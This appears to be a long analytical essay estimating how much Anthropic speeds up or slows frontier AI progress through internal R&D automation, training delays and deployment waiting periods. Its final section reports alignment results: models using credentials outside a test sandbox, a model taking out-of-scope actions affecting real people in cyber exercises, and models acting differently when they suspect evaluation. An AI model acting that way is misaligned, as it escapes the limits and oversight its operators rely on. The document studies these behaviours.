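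Release dates can also mislead outsiders about which models labs already have. Anthropic had its first Claude for about a year before releasing it, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months. In early 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had trained one of its Claude 3.5 models 9 to 12 months earlier, so it had held the model for two to nine months before release, depending on which version he meant. If US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei said in November 2026, a model can spend longer inside a company than the lag between companies that outsiders are trying to measure.

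Even a perfect measurement would show only which lab was ahead. Suppose one lab reaches some level in January and a second reaches it in April. Without the first lab, the second might have needed until September if it had been copying the first, or only until February if the first had been drawing money and staff away from it. The first lab could therefore have brought AI forward by eight months or by one, with the same three-month lag between the labs.

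The lag is even less useful for estimating how much the second lab accelerated AI. Removing the follower does not change the leader's release date, so the simple calculation gives an acceleration of zero. Anthropic was the follower in November 2022, at least in public, but according to Reuters it still brought ChatGPT's release forward. The two labs have since influenced each other. Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, according to Inside Retail, and OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic released a strong update to its own in late 2025.

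A small lag between several labs suggests that losing any one of them would matter less than it would have in 2022, since the others would still be pressing the leader. That supports Karnofsky's view that the marginal damage had fallen. But it assumes that there would have been as many other labs, with as much funding, without the missing one, and part of the case against Anthropic is that its success helped draw them in. Testing that would require evidence from inside the other companies about why they invested when they did, like the account Reuters' sources gave of two weeks at OpenAI.

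## AI doing Anthropic's own research: a speed-up measured from inside

Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next Claude, and in 2026 it published figures on how much faster this makes its staff. Most of the figures appear in *When AI builds itself*, which the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, published in June. Anthropic could measure this speed-up from the inside, whereas outsiders had to infer the effect of ChatGPT's release from dates and anonymous recollections.

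For Anthropic's first four years, the amount of code each engineer merged (added to the company's shared codebase) stayed about constant. It began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code by itself. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

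In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, a new model it was then using internally. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller.

Two of its tests suggest that the gain comes from Claude's skill at running experiments, which has improved much more than its skill at deciding which ones to run. In one, Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The best model achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In the other, Claude sees a real research session up to the point where the researcher took a wrong turn, and proposes the next step. A second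 copy of Claude, which knows how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 percent of cases. Where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

Anthropic estimated that the effect on its overall progress was far less than fourfold. In the April system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, the company said AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of progress, and that a doubling would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing.

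### Why fourfold output is not fourfold progress

That month Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that readers could not tell what the fourfold figure meant. The group's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts with the most literal reading, that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its staff got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt calls this a fourfold serial labour acceleration. Having four times as many employees would be a parallel acceleration, which is worth much less because quadrupling a project's staff doesn't cut its duration to a quarter.

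Employees may have meant something even weaker, that their current work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be true even if much of that work has little value and nobody would have done it by hand.

Even a true fourfold serial acceleration would not make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt's rough formula is:

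research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If labour speeds up fourfold and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and the other third to bigger training runs, which faster staff don't make any bigger. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times the old pace. The exponents are a guess. Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would put overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times the old pace.

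Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's low estimate as well as its high one. If doubling the pace took ten times the reported gain, it would take a fortyfold acceleration. By Greenblatt's formula, a fivefold acceleration is about enough, and a fortyfold one would more than double the pace even with the lowest exponent. Anthropic's statement makes sense only if the poll measured something much looser than labour speed.

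Greenblatt guessed that staff worked about 1.55 times as fast, which by the formula makes progress about 18 percent faster. If Greenblatt had learned that the fourfold figure was literally true, Greenblatt's median estimate of the wait for an AI that fully automates coding would have fallen from 4 years to 1.3, and for one that matches people at AI research from 5 years to 2.5. Almost all of that change comes from concluding that models are already closer to those abilities than they looked, rather than from expecting faster progress from now on. A high productivity figure can therefore be an alarming sign that dangerous AI is near without being much help in estimating how many months Anthropic has brought it forward.

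### Felt speed and measured speed

Good evidence shows that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, so any consistent difference in working time had to come from the AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

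The trial shows that developers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed badly enough to get the direction wrong. It doesn't show that Claude slowed Anthropic down in 2026, because the tools in the trial were much weaker. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, also attributes part of the misjudgement to developers' inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. METR separately had AI agents attempt tasks from the trial on their own. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the agents' code often passed the automatic tests but rarely passed human review.

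METR has not been able to repeat the experiment with better tools. Kwa explains that by 2026, developers preferred working with AI so strongly that a randomized trial was no longer feasible. A trial limited to people who don't mind giving up AI would probably leave out those AI helps most. METR still had surveys, in which engineers and researchers reported being about twice as productive, but its own trial had shown how unreliable such reports can be.

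METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### From lines of code to research speed

Kwa tried to avoid relying on what people feel by starting from the eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and their code output rises by a factor M while AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

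researcher speed-up = M^β

With half the time spent on coding, this is √8, or about 2.8.

The rest of a researcher's job could limit the gain from faster coding, because code is useless without enough thinking to go with it. Kwa argues that the amount of code produced rules out the strictest version of this limit. If each piece of thinking needed a fixed amount of code, making coding instantaneous would only double the time for thinking, so researchers could use only twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, so either the extra code was useful or they wrote a lot that wasn't.

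AI does inflate the count of lines. In METR's trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting the count by the middle of that range, and allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimated speed-up to about 2. Kwa's colleagues at METR also use AI to generate code they would never have written by hand, such as code for diagramming every dependency in a project or redoing all of its statistics for a single check. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but notes that AI probably helps with other parts of the job too.

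The time share matters more than any of this. Kwa used one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. The uncorrected formula gives 1.9 with a share of 30 percent and 4.3 with 70 percent. Anthropic could narrow that range by publishing how its researchers spend their time.

By Greenblatt's formula, if researchers work 2.8 times as fast, research moves 1.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. All three figures are modeled estimates, and only the eightfold increase in code they start from was measured.

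### METR inside Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, its computing power and its staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would have surprised the team.

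The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. From October 2025, the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses of the same tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the later rise looks steeper than it was and some of the measured acceleration is an artefact. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

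METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Unlike the scores, which are observations, the 80 percent figure is a judgement METR made after seeing more evidence than the public can.

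METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, but it means outsiders can't check the best records of this acceleration.

Even so, the assessment changed people's minds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human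 researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down.

Anthropic had also changed its position. In April it described a doubling of its research speed as far off. In its August risk report it said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version called it plausible that the factor did exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

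In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates that the researchers must be about ten times as fast to explain the doubled pace. That is twice what Greenblatt's formula requires, mainly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but I would give it little weight, because METR treated those polls as very loose evidence and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

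### Longer tasks and wider error bars

METR also tests publicly available models, and its best-known measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

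Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The older trend was a doubling every seven months, so the pace has roughly doubled here too. But this doesn't confirm the finding about Anthropic, because the older trend starts years before the period METR used as Anthropic's baseline. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up across the field on three of four measures, and linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

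Long horizons are also hard to measure. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's older test suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. The suite was also nearly too easy for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at the current rate, so anyone using that one result to date a capability could be off by months in either direction.

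The new suite includes longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The models did worse on those, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If dangerous AI needs good judgement about open-ended problems, a doubled pace on checkable tasks may overstate how quickly dangerous AI is approaching.

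### From Anthropic's pace to the world's

Suppose dangerous capabilities are D months away at the old pace, and progress now runs s times as fast. They then arrive earlier by:

months saved = D × (1 − 1/s)

With an invented D of 24 months, METR's different analyses of the index give very different answers:

| Analysis | Pace | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1× | 2 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4× | 7 |
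| Main analysis | 1.9× | 11 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9× | 16 |

The rise in test scores, in the second column, is the last thing in the chain that anyone measured. D is a forecast, and so is the assumption that the pace will stay the same. The pace could rise as models improve or fall as researchers run short of computing power.

These months also can't be counted directly in an estimate of Anthropic's net impact, because they compare Anthropic with a hypothetical Anthropic whose staff have no AI help. An acceleration estimate compares the world with one that has no Anthropic, where other labs would still have coding agents. Alphabet, for example, has said that AI generates half of Google's new code.

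Suppose that without Anthropic the best remaining lab would be three months behind and progressing at 1.7 times the old pace. It would reach the dangerous level after about 17 months, whereas Anthropic, at 1.9 times the old pace, would reach it in a little under 13. Anthropic's existence would then bring the danger forward by about four and a half months rather than eleven. If the other lab could manage only 1.4 times the old pace without Anthropic's example and competition, Anthropic's existence would bring the danger forward by seven and a half months. As with ChatGPT, we would need evidence from inside the other labs to choose between these estimates.

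If Claude also makes Anthropic's alignment researchers faster, some of the speed-up adds to the safety benefit. The poll of 130 people covered research teams across the company, and its median doesn't show whether safety researchers gained more or less than the rest.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone would change which company was in front but accomplish much less than a joint pause. That implies its own share of the acceleration is small, because others would soon do the same work. But it explains its redactions by saying that details of how it works could speed up its rivals. If the speed-up would be noticeable, rivals are not about to discover all of those details themselves, and Anthropic is further ahead in at least some methods than its argument about pausing suggests.

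## The interruptions of 2026: what a pause in training or use delays

The most direct way to find out how much Anthropic speeds up AI would be to stop the company for a while and see what everyone else did. The US government did something a little like that in 2026. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1.

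Economists call such an event a natural experiment if it changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, so that they can compare before and after almost as if they had planned it. Here the change would be the loss of competitive pressure from Anthropic, and the outcome would be how fast its rivals develop AI. If OpenAI and Google had slowed down while Anthropic's best models were off the market, that would suggest Anthropic normally speeds them up.

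Nineteen days is too short to show whether rivals slowed down. The longest time horizon METR measures doubles about every 3.6 months, so it should grow by about 13 percent in 19 days. If every rival had worked a quarter more slowly throughout, it would have grown by about 9 percent. METR's confidence intervals are too wide for it to detect that difference. Release dates wouldn't reliably show a slowdown either, because labs decide what to train months ahead and a launch can slip by three weeks for many reasons.

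Even a longer withdrawal would not have shown how rivals respond when Anthropic falls behind. Taking a model off the market doesn't stop the company's own researchers from using it to build the next one, so rivals had little reason to think Anthropic was falling behind. Some may have worked harder, hoping to win over customers who had lost access to Claude.

The government also slowed Anthropic's most important rival, OpenAI, which at first limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. If OpenAI seemed less hurried that summer, outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was Anthropic's absence or the government's request. In September, Amodei wrote that AI in general had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. A comparison of rivals' progress before and after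 June would therefore probably have shown it speeding up, whatever effect the withdrawal had.

The order would have had a more direct effect if it had also stopped Anthropic from using the models in its own research, but 19 days without them would still have caused little delay. If the withdrawn models made research 10 percent faster than the previous ones did (an invented figure), the delay would have been less than two days.

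### The brakes Anthropic put on itself

On November 30, Amodei announced two interruptions that affect Anthropic's own research. Parekh's newsletter post about the announcement, *AI* (2026), describes the first as a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Other research continues during the delay.

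The second is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the wait. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people understanding what is going on.

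Both interruptions have just begun. The estimates of their effect come from a takeoff model, which simulates how fast AI progresses once AI does much of the research.

### How the takeoff model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with the abilities of current AI and the inputs to AI research, chiefly computing power and human labour. The two abilities it tracks are coding and research taste, which means choosing good directions, picking the right experiments and learning from the results.

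In the model, AI that codes better lets a lab run experiments faster, and AI with better research taste lets it learn more from each one. The lab uses what it learns to build better AI, which speeds up the next round of research. This loop slows as good ideas get harder to find, and because experiments need computing power that extra coders can't supply. If AI's research taste improves fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, which can lead to runaway progress within months. Otherwise, the acceleration fades until the lab gets more computing power.

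The forecasters follow the loop through several milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace a lab's entire coding staff. They date it by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a length they consider sufficient, and adjusting for changes in the inputs and for AI's own help.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researcher's taste, and makes all human AI researchers obsolete.
- A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the top experts at virtually every cognitive task.
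- Artificial superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

The group says that only some of the parameters are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". When it rebuilt the model in December 2025, it pushed back its median date for fully automated coding by three to five years, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. Within a year, it had moved its forecasts much closer again. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, trusted the model's estimate of takeoff speed even less than its estimate of when takeoff begins.

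An estimate of delay can be more reliable than either of the dates used to calculate it. If the model's date for superintelligence is two years too late, it is probably too late by about the same amount with and without the 14-day wait, so most of the error cancels. But the delay still depends on how quickly the loop speeds up, which is the part Kokotajlo trusted least.

### Why six weeks can delay AI by less than two weeks can

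Lifland used the model to estimate how much both of Anthropic's measures delay AI progress. The six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait, if it applies throughout takeoff, delays the Superhuman AI Researcher by about 2 weeks and TED-AI by about 4 weeks.

The pretraining delay does so little because it happens only once and research continues during it. For six weeks, Anthropic's staff and its existing models can keep finding better training methods, and the run that starts in January can use all of them at once. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this build-up an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as one reason to delay the use of models within a lab instead of their training.

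A waiting period happens again with every new model, and it costs more as research speeds up. Suppose better AI makes research 5 percent faster every week. Researchers who have to use two-week-old models then work about 10 percent more slowly than they could, and lose about three days a month. If research is getting 10 percent faster every week, they lose about six. Adding up the losses gives a rough approximation:

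delay ≈ length of the wait × ln(R)

R is the factor by which better AI speeds up research between the start of the waits and the milestone, and ln is the natural logarithm. The delay is longer than the wait once R passes about 2.7. If R is 10, a 14-day wait delays the milestone by about 32 days. R excludes any speedup from more computing power, because a wait doesn't affect that speedup.

This approximation is much simpler than the AI Futures model, but it explains why later milestones slip further. It also shows why the delay isn't even longer. Gould and Bostock (2026) write in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

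### Milestones and assumptions

Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model themselves and measured the delay to superintelligence. Their results look higher than Lifland's until the milestones are set side by side:

| Wait before each new model's use in research | Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | TED-AI (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
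| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delay from the 14-day wait grows steadily from one milestone to the next. By the approximation above, this would happen if AI had made research about 2.7 times faster by the first milestone, 7 times by the second and 14 times by the third. Different milestones could therefore explain most of the difference between 4 weeks and 37 days, without any disagreement about how AI progress works.

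The longer wait follows the same pattern if Lifland's 3.5 months corresponds to the 60-day end of the range. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days is then about three weeks longer, for a later milestone. A 60-day wait is a little over four times as long as a 14-day wait but causes only 3.4 times the delay. One likely reason is that a lab in the middle of a fast takeoff would finish more models before the first 60-day wait ended, so several waits would overlap.

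Other differences come from assumptions. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) gets 84 days of delay from a 14-day wait by assuming that six more generations of Claude lead to the point of no return and that nothing useful happens during the waits. This is generous to Anthropic, as Häggström intended. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the old one would still do half as much work during the wait, and the six waits would delay that point by 42 days.

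Lifland also generously assumes that the 60 to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might be able to use a series of slightly better versions without waiting. annawang's version tries to prevent this by requiring a lab to register each saved version of a new model with an auditor and wait a fixed number of days before using it for anything except safety testing.

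The largest uncertainty for Anthropic's own 14-day wait is what other labs do. If Anthropic would have reached a milestone ten days before its nearest rival, a four-week delay at Anthropic alone would push back the date the world reaches that milestone by only ten days. If the rival would have been first, Anthropic's delay would not change the date unless the rival also slowed down. In the simulation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down when one lab holds back, but less than they would under a rule that applied to every lab.

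The effects of restraint could spread further through imitation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing US labs would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker methods to steal. The same argument applies, less strongly, to any lab whose rivals copy it.

For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. A cap like this slows research immediately, while a waiting period has its largest effect once AI is doing most of the research. For that reason, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post from the same group, suggests combining a cap with a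 waiting period.

### What the time would be worth

The people who calculate these delays in days are much vaguer about how much the delays would improve safety. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and the 60 to 90-day wait "helpful". Larsen and Dean say a year's delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to adopt a more lasting policy. Amodei also doesn't quantify how much an extra year or two would reduce the risk.

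Amodei argues that researchers can learn more from current models than from those of 2023. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. These are good reasons to value a month more highly now, but Amodei doesn't estimate how much more.

Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals wouldn't produce a delay of a year or two. Their figure of 126 days is about a third of a year, and even Lifland's highest figure for a 90-day wait is five months. If Amodei is right about what a year or two could achieve, his proposed law would need a wait several times longer, or a cap on computing power as well.

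In the November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough for much stronger systems.

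### A number for a year

The AI Futures Project has given one example that estimates how much a slowdown would reduce risk. It supposes that an unrestricted takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government limits it would reduce that chance to about 40 percent. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan treats this system as equivalent to a 12-month pause. On that assumption, each month of pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by an average of 2.9 percentage points.

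The calculation of Anthropic's overall effect depends on a figure for risk per month, and this is about as close as anyone has come to publishing one. Gan describes the 75 and 40 percent as judgements for an illustrative scenario, and chooses the productivity of safety research to fit them. The fit requires a year of ordinary safety work to remove 64 percent of the danger from every later model. Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this productivity in units of risk.

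Small errors in it would matter a lot. In that paper's scenario, keeping the danger below about 1 percent a month requires making the final model 57 times safer, which takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety research. If the research were half as productive, it would take over 34 months, longer than the scenario's entire 30-month takeoff, which includes a year's delay.

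The example also helps explain how Amodei can talk about a year or two and Lifland about many years. Lowering the risk from 75 to 40 percent removes about 63 percent of the accumulated hazard. The table below applies the same proportional reduction to each further year of delay and to lower starting risks. It leaves out the danger of waiting with models that are already risky, and assumes safety research doesn't have diminishing returns.

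| Risk with no delay | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Average value of a month in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 17% | 2.5% | 2.9 points |
| 25% | 10% | 4% | 0.5% | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.5 points |

If the starting risk is 10 percent, it falls below 2 percent in about 20 months. If it is 75 percent, getting that low takes more than four years, even though safety research is equally productive in both cases. Two people could therefore agree on what a year of alignment work achieves and still disagree about whether a year or two is enough. Gan's simulation gives a similar result for the high starting risk, where a rule that slowed every lab equally would stretch takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

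The same monthly values apply to Anthropic's measures if those measures delay AI progress worldwide by as much as Lifland's medians suggest. A delay of 2 to 3 days would be worth about a quarter of a point at the highest starting risk and 0.04 points at the lowest. A four-week delay would be worth 2.7 and 0.5 points respectively. These values differ only because the two people started with different estimates of the risk.

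### Bostrom's trade-off

The table holds the productivity of safety research fixed, although that is probably the harder quantity to estimate. Nick Bostrom varies it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, using assumed values for the starting risk and the yearly rate of safety progress. He doesn't claim to have measured either.

Those inputs imply that, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the first month of waiting lowers the risk by about 0.04 percentage points if safety work removes 1 percent of the risk each year, 0.4 points at 10 percent a year, 2.8 points at 50 percent, and 16 points at 99 percent. People who agree about the starting risk could therefore differ almost 400-fold in their estimates of what that month achieves. Bostrom says the extreme rates may be unrealistic, but the reductions at the two middle rates still differ by a factor of six.

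A month is worth little at either extreme of alignment difficulty, as estimates using the same inputs show. A person who thinks alignment is very hard might put the starting risk at 90 percent and yearly progress at 1 percent, which makes the first month worth less than 0.1 percentage points. A person who thinks it is easy might put the starting risk at 5 percent and yearly progress at 50 percent, which makes the first month worth about 0.3 points.

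Bostrom also counts the deaths that occur during a delay, which the other estimates leave out. About 170,000 people die every day of causes that a superintelligence might be able to prevent. In his model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. Roughly 0.2 percent of them die in a month of waiting. If the launch has only a 50 percent chance of going well, half of those people would have died in the launch anyway, so the month has to reduce the risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worth it. At 1 percent safety progress a year, a month reduces the risk by less than that, so launching immediately is the best choice in the model.

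By this standard, which counts only people who are already alive, a delay can lower the risk of catastrophe and still be a mistake. Bostrom notes that earlier work, which also counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be justified if they lowered existential risk. Somebody who accepts that view would want the extra month even if it lowered the risk by far less than 0.1 points.

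Häggström values Anthropic's short waits for the extra time they give people to live, and doesn't expect them to prevent a catastrophe. Three more months of life would normally be welcome, he writes, but the company could also abandon the project. In Bostrom's model, ordinary life before superintelligence is nearly worthless compared with the centuries that might follow it. But Häggström thinks the likely alternative is that everyone dies, so for him those months are most of a delay's benefit.

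### Safety work without a delay

An estimate of how long an interruption delays AI also leaves out its other effects. If Anthropic used the six weeks before pretraining to make its next model much harder to steal, for example, little of the benefit would come from dangerous AI arriving 2 or 3 days later.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulates a case with no delay. Labs move computing power from customers to safety research, do most of the extra work early, and reach every level of capability on the same date as they would have otherwise. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 if it starts lower. An estimate of acceleration would not reflect this benefit because the dates don't change. The size of the benefit depends on an assumption about how much risk a month of safety research removes.

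## Alignment research: from better test results to lower risk

Safety research mostly produces test scores and rarely measures risk directly, so anyone who wants to know how much risk it removes has to start from those scores.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a large improvement over Mythos 5, a model from June. It had tested the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

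That is a thirteenfold improvement in five months, and it matters because a model that takes access it wasn't given is harder to control. But converting the improvement into percentage points of risk would require knowing whether the score reflects behaviour in real use, whether the better behaviour would last in a much more capable model, whether rivals would have made the same improvement, and whether the bad behaviour could have led to a catastrophe.

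The result also looks better than it should because the starting point, Mythos 5, was unusually bad. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran cybersecurity exercises with it in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. The sandbox figure was already down to 3.3 percent with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, so Mythos 5.2 barely improved on it. Any credit given to Anthropic for the fall from 39 percent should take into account that it also trained Mythos 5, the model with that score.

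### Does the score describe real use?

AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and published the findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it might be under evaluation. Anthropic's testers also noticed that it voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and the company says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

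A model may consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and it may believe it and behave no differently. The estimated rate of misbehaviour without suspicion depends heavily on whether suspicion changes behaviour. Suppose Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96 percent of the sandbox scenarios, and that suspicion always stopped it from misbehaving. All the misbehaviour would then come from the other 4 percent, where the rate would be 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78 percent, which is twice the rate for Mythos 5. If suspicion made no difference, the rate without it would be the measured 3.1 percent.

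The 78 percent is an extreme bound that relies on a figure from a different test. A better measure would be the share of cases in which suspicion changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

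If suspicion of being tested prevented all misbehaviour in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, the rate in the remaining 57 percent would be about 5.4 percent, still a large improvement on 39 percent. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

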